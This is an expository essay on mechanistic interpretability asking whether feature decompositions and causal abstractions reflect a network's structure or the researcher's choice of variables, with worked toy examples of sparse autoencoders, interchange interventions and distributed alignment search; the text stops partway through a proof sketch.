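# Do interpretability decompositions track a network's causal structure or the researcher's concepts?

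## Activations, features and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Researchers usually start by dividing the network's internal activity into parts that they hope will be easier to understand than the whole. Two attempts at the same division can produce different parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activity into a long list of candidate features. The two runs used the same settings and the same data in the same order, and differed only in their random starting values. Some features appeared on both lists, such as one for percentage signs and one for adverbs of frequency like "often". But one list also had a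 feature for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and the feature matched to it on the other list responded to odd characters inside longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose chose that pair to illustrate a mismatch, so it is not typical. Still, the Supreme Court feature was not just noise, since a short written description of it predicted well when it would be active. The network may really have a part for such citations, or one training run may have happened to divide the activity that way.

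### Layers, activations and neurons

Pythia, like most current language models, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. A token's vector at a given layer is called the activation at that layer.

A transformer layer adds to the vector it receives. If h is the activation that enters, and one leaves out a normalisation step, the layer computes

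h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer. Attn stands for the attention block, whose parts (attention heads) move information between tokens. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a block that works on each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of the field, the activation at any depth is the initial encoding of the token plus everything that earlier blocks have added, so one can trace contributions back to single components.

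Each neuron in the MLP block takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, traditionally ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, rotating the coordinates would change the result, so the neurons' own axes matter to the computation. Such a set of axes is called a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis in theory, but some of its coordinates do stand out in practice. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

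All this makes the neuron an obvious candidate for the unit of explanation, and for some years researchers treated it as one. But they found neurons that are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) observes that polysemanticity prevents a concise account of what a network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads are also polysemantic and that whole layers seem too coarse to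 serve as units of explanation.

### Superposition and directions

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Two features, f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A readout that takes ReLU(h) for f₁ and ReLU(−h) for f₂ gets both right unless both are present, because h is then 0, just as when neither is. If each feature independently occurs on one input in a hundred, both occur on one in ten thousand, so sharing causes few errors when features are rare. This requires a nonlinear readout, since the best linear one recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are.

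Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that fires for two features. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, for this kind of reason.

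Talk of features as directions rests on a further assumption, the linear representation hypothesis: networks encode information in directions (or linear subspaces) of activation space. In its simplest form an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is the strength of that feature on the input at hand. On the strong version every concept works like this, on the weak version only some do. Sharkey and colleagues judge the strong version false for some models and the weak one reasonably well supported.

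### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a set of directions from recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer vector z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices and c and b are constant offsets, all of them learned. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, each column of D is that latent's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The word "latent" is deliberately modest. It refers to a unit of the SAE, and it takes a further claim to say that the unit corresponds to a feature of the network. Training adjusts the SAE to make the following sum small, on average, over a great many activations:

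‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared distance on the left is the reconstruction error, which penalizes an SAE for rebuilding the activation inaccurately. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which favors using few latents at a time and small values. The researcher sets its weight, λ. Researchers also hold every direction at length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to compensate. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each activation.

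A two-number activation illustrates the effect of the sparsity penalty. The vector (3, 3) is 3 times the direction (1, 0) plus 3 times the direction (0, 1), with a penalty of 6λ. It is also about 4.24 times the single diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of 4.24λ. Both reconstruct the activation equally well, but the penalty favors the diagonal direction because it gives a sparser description, whether or not the network's own representation is sparse.

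The training objective does not depend on what the network later does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the effects on the network's output can then serve as a check. The researcher also chooses the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues decomposed one layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and larger dictionaries tend to split a broad latent into narrower ones (feature splitting).

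### Changing a network's state

A dictionary lists the features a layer may represent. To explain a behaviour, researchers also need to know how the network's parts affect one another. They often describe this as a circuit, a subgraph of the network that they claim produces the behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. Researchers test such claims by altering the network's internal state partway through a computation and observing the effect on the output.

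A simple example network has two inputs, a and b, and two neurons, n₁ = ReLU(a + b) and n₂ = ReLU(a − b). Its output is y = 3n₁ + n₂. When a = 3 and b = 1, the neurons have the values 4 and 2, and the output is 14.

Ablation removes a part, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. With n₂ at zero, the output drops from 14 to 12.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. Adding twice the direction (1, 1) changes the activation from (4, 2) to (6, 4) and raises the output to 22. In a language model, researchers add a latent's direction and observe how the text changes.

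An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's state on one input with the value that part takes on another input. The input a = 5, b = 2 gives the neurons the values 7 and 3. If we run the network on the original input but set n₁ to 7, the state is (7, 2) and the output is 23.

One can also swap a combination of neurons. In these examples, half the sum of the two neurons equals a, and half their difference equals b. Replacing the half-sum with its value from the second input, 5, and leaving the half-difference at 1 sets the neurons to (6, 4) and the output to 22. This is the output one would predict if the network stored a and b and returned 4a + 2b.

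### What is in dispute

Everything in the small network can be inspected, and in principle the same is true of a large one. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* makes this point by comparison with the brain: researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, can record every neuron at once, can silence or stimulate any of them, and can try any input. They still cannot say why the mathematics produces the network's behaviour. The weights fix the causal relations among neurons, and anyone with the weights can compute them. The dispute is about which higher-level variables describe the computation, and whether facts about the network or the preferences of researchers determine the choice of variables.

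Even the toy network has two candidate descriptions, one in terms of n₁ and n₂ and the other in terms of a and b. For the states above, both give the right output after every intervention, but they differ in what counts as a single change. Ablating n₂ changes one neuron but both stored values, moving a from 3 to 2 and b from 1 to 2. The network's arithmetic does not fit both descriptions equally well, however, because when b is larger than a, the ReLU holds n₂ at zero and half the sum of the neurons is no longer a. Causal models, and the relation of causal abstraction between them, allow stricter comparisons of this kind.

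Sharkey and colleagues describe the general problem as how to carve a network "at its joints". Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made up of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They left the question open but thought it significant that similar features appeared in different models. After comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds, Paulo and Belrose lean towards the post-hoc view and recommend treating an SAE's output as a useful way to divide activation space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that latents that fail to reappear when an SAE is retrained lie, as a group, in a region of activation space that does reappear. This suggests an intermediate reading, in which the region belongs to the network but the choice of axes within it depends at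 least partly on the SAE's training run.

### Four claims about a feature

Some of the disagreement comes from treating four claims about a feature as one: that it can be read from the activations, that it has a human name, that it is useful to researchers, and that the network computes with it. Some of these claims can be true of a feature when others are false.

Readability is the weakest of them. If the toy network's output is changed to y = n₁ + n₂, which equals 2a, half the difference of the neurons still gives b exactly. But raising b from 1 to 2 only changes the neurons from (4, 2) to (5, 1), and the output stays at 6, so the network represents b without using it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, makes the same distinction for refusals. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations that a model will refuse a request,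 then refusal is decodable at that layer, but the layer may not compute refusal. Failure to read a feature is also inconclusive, at least with a linear classifier, as the example of two features sharing one number shows.

Researchers usually name a latent by giving a language model the passages on which the latent is most active, asking for a description, and scoring how well the description predicts the latent's activity on new text. Names are easy to obtain this way. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which latents from SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still received plausible descriptions. A feature can also matter without having a name. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network reuses across contexts but that people have no word for.

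How useful a latent is depends on the task. Sharkey and colleagues mention one that tracked the grammatical acceptability of sentences more accurately than the dataset's official labels. Anyone who wants to detect ungrammatical sentences has reason to use it, regardless of what the language model does with that direction.

Showing that a network computes with a feature requires interventions, and even these leave room for doubt. If steering along a direction makes a model refuse, Joshi and colleagues accept only that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, not that the direction is *the* refusal mechanism. A model can respond to a change in its activations that never occurs in normal operation, and a different edit might have the same effect. Shi and colleagues accordingly place causal effect below faithfulness on their scale of claims. They call an account faithful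 if it also predicts how the network's internals and behaviour respond to interventions that the account was not fitted to.

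## Causal structure depends on a choice of variables

The claim that a network computes with a feature is causal, meaning that it is about how changing one variable changes another. Causal abstraction, a theory that interpretability researchers adopted from the general study of causation, gives an exact way to compare rival sets of variables, such as the two for the toy network. The theory applies only after someone has chosen the variables, or at least a range to choose them from.

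### Causal models

A causal model is a set of variables together with a function for each one that gives its value from the values of certain other variables, its parents. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small circuit as their example. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, and three gates:

B₁ = eq(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = eq(A₃, A₄)

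C = eq(B₁, B₂)

Here eq returns 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 if they differ. The circuit checks whether the left pair of inputs match, whether the right pair match, and whether those two answers agree. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) gives 1, because neither pair matches, while (1, 1, 1, 0) gives 0. Psychologists call this problem hierarchical equality and use versions of it to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. Some once argued that neural networks could not learn it in a way that generalises.

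A hard intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0) the circuit has B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. Setting B₂ to 1 cuts it off from A₃ and A₄, and C becomes 1. The interchange interventions in the toy network are also hard interventions, and their constant comes from a run on another input. Researchers can also make more elaborate edits, such as replacing a gate with a different gate or giving it new parents.

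A neural network is a causal model with one variable per neuron. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out tests of whether a smaller model with intelligible variables accurately describes the network.

### Matching interventions at two levels

The most general test is exact transformation. It needs two maps. One, τ, turns states of the low-level model L into states of the high-level model H. The other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. Then H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

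τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the high-level model H. If the two resulting states always match, H correctly predicts the translated result of every intervention within the scope of ω. The test doesn't cover interventions outside that scope.

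The interventions at each level must also work like separate controls. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues formalize this as an "intervention algebra", which has two conditions. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on a variable must override an earlier one on the same variable. Ordinary hard interventions meet both conditions. So do operations that fix a single digit of a stored number, so its digits can serve as variables even if the system stores the number as a whole. Flipping a value between 0 and 1 fails the second condition, because flipping twice is different from flipping once.

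Constructive abstraction is a more specific relation, and closer to what people usually mean by a higher-level description. The researcher sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, possibly leaving some out. A map takes each group's joint state to a value of its high-level variable. Interventions always set whole groups. If τ and ω, built from these maps, satisfy the equation above, H is a constructive abstraction of L. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every grouping of this kind breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

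### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote the weights of a small ReLU network by hand so that the equality circuit would abstract it. The network takes four numbers, and for this example each is 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the left pair match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1, and which one depends on which input is larger. The neurons h₃ and h₄ do the same for the right pair. The second hidden layer compares the results:

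g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

The output is

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

and the researcher reads y = 0 as the answer 1 (the relations agree) and any positive y as the answer 0.

The alignment of the circuit with the network pairs each A with the corresponding x, and C with y. B₁ corresponds to the neurons h₁ and h₂, and is 1 if they are equal. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄, with the same rule. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

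The table below shows two inputs and one interchange intervention. The intervention runs the network on (1, 1, 1, 0) but sets h₁ and h₂ to the values they have when the input is (0, 1, 1, 1).

| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ | y | Circuit: B₁, B₂, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Input (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
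| (1, 1, 1, 0) with h₁, h₂ from (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

Both ordinary runs give the answer 0, but the mixed run gives 1. The circuit predicts this because setting B₁ to 0 while B₂ stays at 0 makes them equal. An account that matched only the network's ordinary outputs would have no basis for that prediction.

The other cases follow because the output depends on the first hidden layer only through the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. On 0/1 inputs, each sum is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one. If the sums differ, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both are 0, y is 0. If both are 1, the weighted total is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. Replacing h₁ and h₂ with their values from another input gives the first sum its value on that input and leaves the second unchanged. The network and circuit therefore agree after every such swap, and the same holds for h₃ and h₄,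 so the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network.

The minus signs in the last step are essential because, with +0.99 in both places, two mismatched pairs would give y = 1.98 and the wrong answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger network for the same task, with three shapes as inputs. Its output is again the difference between the two mismatches, minus slightly less than their sum. They used a program to check that the equality algorithm abstracts this network, including under all 531,441 interventions that replace both intermediate variables at once.

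The small network also shows that an abstraction can hold for some inputs and fail for others. On the input (0, 1, 0, 200), neither pair matches, so the answer should be 1. But the weighted total is 199 − 0.99 × 201, or 0.01, and the network outputs 0. The circuit describes the network on 0/1 inputs but would be a poor guide to its behavior on arbitrary numbers.

The alignment also fails for hidden states that no input produces. Suppose a researcher sets h₁ and h₂ both to 1 while the right-hand pair matches. Under the alignment, equal neurons represent a matching pair, so the circuit predicts the answer 1. The network adds the neurons, gets 2, and outputs 0.02, which means 0. The definition avoids this conflict by leaving the map undefined for such states. The alignment uses the difference between the neurons, while the network uses their sum, and the two carry the same information only on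 states that inputs can produce.

### One system, two sets of parts

Constructive abstraction discards detail. Recarving (the literature also says translation) keeps all of it and changes the parts. It is a one-to-one change of variables, so anyone who has the values of the old variables can work out the new ones and the reverse. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a second circuit with the same inputs and outputs as the equality circuit:

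D₁ = eq(A₁, A₂)

D₂ = eq(eq(A₁, A₂), eq(A₃, A₄))

C = D₂

This circuit stores whether the left pair match, stores the final answer, and copies the answer out. Call it the copying circuit, and the earlier one the comparing circuit. To turn states of the copying circuit into states of the comparing circuit, keep the inputs and C as they are and set

B₁ = D₁, B₂ = eq(D₁, D₂)

The map loses no information, because D₂ can be recovered as eq(B₁, B₂). It turns the functions of the copying circuit into exactly those of the comparing circuit.

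On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the comparing circuit has B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0, and the copying circuit has D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0 and C = 0. Setting B₁ to 0 changes the output to 1, but setting D₁ to 0 leaves the output at 0 because no other variable has D₁ as a parent. Yet B₁ and D₁ have the same value on every input and the same meaning, "the left pair match".

The conflict disappears if we translate the interventions as well as the states. Setting D₁ to 0 puts the copying circuit in the state D₁ = 0, D₂ = 0, which translates to B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 in the comparing circuit. The single change to D₁ therefore corresponds to changes in both B₁ and B₂, whose effects on the output cancel. In the other direction, setting B₁ alone to 0 corresponds to setting D₁ to 0 and replacing the function for D₂ with one that returns 1 exactly when A₃ and A₄ differ. On this input, these edits correctly give D₂ = 1 and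 C = 1.

So "B₁ causes C" is short for "changing B₁ while leaving B₂'s function alone changes C", and "D₁ does not cause C" is short for "changing D₁ while leaving D₂'s function alone does not change C". Both are true, and they do not conflict because they describe different interventions. Which variables are causes therefore depends on which interventions count as basic, that is, as changes to one thing at a time. The formal theory does not favor any choice of basic interventions, since Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every recarving is an exact transformation and that the compound edits that go with it always form an intervention algebra.

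Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two relations in their account of what it takes to run an algorithm. On their view, a system implements an algorithm if some permitted recarving of the system has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. The account therefore depends heavily on which recarvings are permitted, which they leave open.

### Which interventions count as basic

Philosophers call this the problem of variable choice. On James Woodward's 2003 interventionist account of causation, a cause is something whose manipulation would change the effect, and explaining something means saying what would have happened if things had been different. The account separates causes from non-causes once the variables are chosen, but it gives less guidance on choosing them. Geiger, Harding and Icard, who work broadly within this account, accept that on a minimal version of it, nothing is wrong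 with a recarved description, because the description gives full control over every what-if question that the high-level model covers.

Woodward and others have proposed further standards, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues link two of them, stability and proportionality, to their operations on models. Stability matters when dropping variables, because a causal relation is more useful if it still holds when the neglected background changes. Proportionality matters when merging values, and they illustrate it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, saying that a target's being crimson caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Likewise, in the ReLU network, "the left pair differ" is a better cause of the output than "h₂ is 1", because the output would be the same if h₁ were 1 instead.

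That is a fact about the network, given that the output is what needs explaining. But if anything, the standards favour the copying circuit over the comparing circuit, because D₂ fixes C whatever the other variables do, whereas raising B₁ raises C when B₂ is 1 and lowers it when B₂ is 0. Anyone who feels that the comparing circuit better explains how a system solves the task must have some other reason.

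One could try to derive the variables from actions. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) point out in *Phenomenological Causality* that identifying interventions is circular. To decide whether an action is an intervention on X, we have to know whether it affected everything else only through X, which already requires a causal model. They propose taking a set of elementary actions as given and defining the causal structure so that each one changes the mechanism of just one variable. If the elementary actions are setting B₁ and setting B₂, the causal structure is that of the comparing circuit, and if they are setting D₁ and setting D₂, it is that of the copying circuit. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) also grounds causal models in actions but does not require the actions to be elementary, and it reports a technical flaw in Janzing and Garrido Mejia's definition.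 The flaw does not affect the general idea that a causal graph is valid relative to a set of actions.

The proposal is attractive when people can intervene in only some ways. A doctor can give a drug but cannot set a patient's blood pressure without changing anything else in the body, so the available actions narrow the choice of variables. They narrow it little in neural networks, because researchers can edit whatever they like and can set either B₁ or D₁ with a few lines of code.

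Researchers have reasons to prefer some interventions to others, depending on what they want to find out. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues contrast steering with interchange interventions, which swap part of the network's state between two inputs. Steering can push an activation along a direction in which it never varies from input to input. This may change what a language model writes, but swapping that component between inputs would do nothing because its value is always the same. In their view, researchers who omit interchange interventions may learn how to control the network's reasoning but will not learn how it reasons. The preference is well motivated because interchange interventions insert only values that the network itself produces, but researchers still have to choose which part of the state to swap.

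### Whether the network's own parts settle it

One could choose the variables according to the network's parts. Janzing and Garrido Mejia intend their approach for domains where causality is more abstract than hard-wired links between tangible objects, whereas a network seems to have such links between its neurons. In the hand-built ReLU network, treating neurons as the basic units favours the comparing circuit. The neurons h₁ and h₂ hold B₁, h₃ and h₄ hold B₂, and a researcher can change either pair without changing the other.

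After a modest change of variables, the copying circuit is also an abstraction of the network. Suppose we replace h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference, and do the same for h₃ and h₄. Apart from scale, this rotates each pair's axes by 45 degrees. The difference h₁ − h₂ is 0 when the left pair match and 1 or −1 when they do not, so it can serve as D₁. The two sums, taken together as one variable, can serve as D₂, which is 1 when they are equal. Since the output depends only on the sums, replacing the difference with its value from another input never changes the output, as the copying circuit predicts. Replacing both sums gives the other input's output, also as predicted.

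On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), replacing h₁ − h₂ with its value from (0, 1, 1, 1) puts the neurons at −0.5 and 0.5, and y stays at 0.01. Replacing h₁ + h₂ instead puts both neurons at 0.5, and y drops to 0, which changes the answer. Both quantities indicate, on every input, whether the left pair match, but only h₁ + h₂ affects the output. That difference is a fact about the network, whatever the quantities are called. The researcher chooses which quantity to call the network's variable for "the left pair match".

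Here there is a reason, independent of human concepts, to favour the comparing circuit. It also correctly predicts what happens when a researcher changes one sum and leaves the other, whereas the copying circuit treats the two sums as a single unit and makes no prediction about changing only one. The two abstract circuits did not differ in this way. When abstractions describe an actual network, one can cover more of the possible interventions on it than another, but a description that covers more is also longer, and the neuron-by-neuron description covers the most.

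Trained networks weaken the case for neurons further. In earlier work that both papers describe, Geiger and others trained a network on hierarchical equality and looked for sets of neurons that could serve as B₁ and B₂, but found none. When they allowed a rotation of a hidden layer, they found an alignment under which the equality algorithm abstracts the network. The same network, with the same weights, therefore implements the algorithm if rotated axes may count as parts, but not if only neurons may.

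A network's architecture guides some choices of variables more firmly than others. The layers run in a fixed order, so no variable in a late layer can cause one in an earlier layer during a single pass, and attention heads and token positions mark real divisions in how information moves. But the residual stream has no privileged basis in theory, and MLP neurons are often polysemantic. Neurons also belong to only one level of description. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues mention hardware operating on bits and the assembly code it runs as two causal models of one process, and a neuron is more abstract than either. Insisting that variables be physical parts would therefore lead to transistors rather than neurons.

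Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues respond by leaving the choice of units open. They count any set of variables as features if recarving the network into new variables gives access to them and interventions on them form an intervention algebra. Rotations qualify, and so do the outputs of a probe or of a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder would qualify only if it reconstructed activations without error, which never happens in practice. They treat the usefulness of a given set of features as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

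Geiger, Harding and Icard look to prediction for the missing constraint. They grant that the copying circuit implements the comparing algorithm in their minimal sense, but they share some of the intuition that it would be odd to explain the circuit's success that way. They trace this intuition to the fact that people rarely want an explanation to cover only one fixed list of inputs and outputs. Suppose a child succeeds at hierarchical equality with shapes on the left and faces on the right. If she judges whether each pair matches and then compares the judgements, she should also manage pairs of arrows, once she can tell up from down. An algorithm supports such predictions only if the variables that implement it are native to the way the system works, so that new inputs reach them in the right form. The system determines whether it succeeds on new inputs. But Geiger, Harding and Icard add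 that the right limits on recarving may differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks, and that claims of implementation remain tied to explanatory aims.

### Testing an algorithm against a trained network

Few real networks match a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers need a measure that comes in degrees. The usual one is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (interventions after which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts) ÷ (interventions tried)

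In each trial, the researcher runs the network on a base input and replaces an internal value with the one from a source input. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. The hand-built network has an IIA of 1 for the comparing circuit. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

IIA is one of many possible measures of approximate abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction in general using a similarity score for pairs of states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the scores, all chosen to suit the situation. An IIA of 0.9 therefore depends on which interventions were used and in what proportions.

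To compute IIA at all, one needs to know which part of the network to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the standard method for finding it. An example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues is small enough to follow by hand. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden values are the inputs turned through 20 degrees:

u₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

u₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

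The network outputs 1 when 1.28u₁ + 0.60u₂ equals 2 (with unrounded weights) and 0 otherwise.

The search begins with a hypothesised algorithm, which here stores the two inputs as separate variables, V₁ and V₂, and outputs 1 if both are 1.

Next the researcher fixes a partition by choosing a layer (and, in a language model, a token position) and deciding how many dimensions each variable gets. With two hidden values and two variables, each variable gets one dimension. A later version, boundless DAS, learns the number of dimensions instead.

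Then comes the rotation. Without one, the researcher would have to pair V₁ with u₁. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. Swapping V₁ in the algorithm makes both variables 1, so the predicted output is 1. Swapping u₁ in the network gives the state (0.94, 0.94), for which the weighted sum is about 1.77, so the output is 0. If the researcher first turns both hidden states back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 0). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and turning that forward again gives (1.28, 0.60), for which the weighted sum is 2 and the output is 1. In general, with R for the rotation and P for the operation that keeps only the dimensions for the variable in question, the new activation is

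h_new = Rᵀ(P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base)

where Rᵀ undoes the rotation and I − P keeps the remaining dimensions. In a real network nobody knows the angle beforehand. DAS starts with some rotation, performs many swaps, measures how far the network's outputs are from those that the algorithm predicts, and adjusts R by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's weights stay frozen throughout.

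Finally, the researcher measures IIA with the learned rotation on base and source inputs not used in training. Otherwise, a high score could merely reflect the rotation's fit to the swaps it was trained on.

The example has sixteen possible pairs of base and source. Swapping the rotated coordinate that corresponds to V₁ gives the predicted output for all sixteen, an IIA of 1. Swapping u₁ gives it for thirteen, an IIA of 0.81. An IIA means little without a baseline. Here the predicted output is 0 for twelve of the sixteen pairs, so a network that always output 0 would score 0.75, only slightly less than swapping u₁ does.

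A middling score can mislead even when it is well above the baseline. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to evaluate the formula "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", in which each o is a statement that two symbols are the same or that they differ. The model was right on 99.7% of test cases. They deliberately tried a crude hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer, and DAS found an alignment with an IIA of about 0.78 at one position in layer 7. They then sorted the inputs into groups within which swaps had the predicted effect in both directions. In one group "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the answer was the same as o₃, and a subspace that tracks only o₃ can look like one that holds the answer. In the other group "o₁ and o₂" was true, so the answer was true regardless of o₃. Swaps between the groups mostly failed. This pattern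 suggested that the hypothesis was missing a variable, "o₁ and o₂", and not that the subspace held an imprecise copy of the final answer, as the score of 0.78 had seemed to indicate. When Li and colleagues added the variable and searched again, DAS found a near-perfect alignment for it at another position.

This is evidence that the network constrains the choice of variables, since a poor hypothesis failed systematically, in a way that led to a better one. But the researchers also limited the choice by supplying the candidate variables and by using DAS, which considers only rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable in a form that linear methods cannot find, which gives some support for using rotations. But small recurrent networks do use such forms. More flexible maps would find alignments that rotations miss,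 but they can also overfit. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions and with no restriction on the map, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it, so finding an alignment would no longer be evidence for a particular algorithm.

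## Whether every network implements every algorithm

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a simple view of computation, almost any physical system runs almost any program. The simple view requires only a mapping from the system's states to the program's states that puts the program's states in the right order. For example, if a program passes through state A, then B, then A again, we can label the state of a rock warming in the sun A in the first minute, B in the second and A in the third. The rock is never at the same temperature twice, so none of its states gets two different labels, and on this view it has run the program.

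David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the simple view sets too weak a condition for implementing a computation. A computer given a different input would have gone through different states, but the labels on the rock have no bearing on what the rock would have done otherwise. The argument also treats each state as a single unstructured whole. On Chalmers's account, a computational state has several components, each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the causal relations among those parts must mirror the program's transitions.

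Causal abstraction requires separate variables that respond correctly to interventions, so it looks like an exact version of this reply. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that it blocks the argument only if researchers restrict the changes of variables they allow.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns alignment maps, which are one-to-one functions φ that turn the activation at a layer into the same number of new coordinates. In the usual form of distributed alignment search (DAS), φ is a rotation. Swaps work the same way with any other φ, and φ⁻¹ turns the mixed coordinates back into an activation.

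Take any algorithm for a task and any network that meets these five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activation.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output there is some activation at that layer that makes the network choose it outright, without a tie.
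4. The algorithm fits. Each of its variables can have a neuron of its own, with earlier variables in earlier layers and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Then every algorithm that solves the task and fits in the network has an alignment map with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, meaning that every interchange intervention produces the output that the algorithm predicts. This includes swaps of several variables at once and swaps whose values come from runs that already contained a swap.

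### How the proof works

The two-input network that illustrated DAS is a small example. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, in which case its hidden values satisfy 1.28u₁ + 0.60u₂ = 2. A roundabout algorithm for the same task first computes V, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. It then outputs 1 if x₁ is 1 and V is 0.

No rotation aligns this algorithm with the network. Under the algorithm, replacing V in a run on (1, 0) with its value from either (1, 1) or (0, 0) should change the output to 1. Each swap would have to raise the weighted sum from 1 to 2, but no single direction in the hidden layer allows both swaps to do this.

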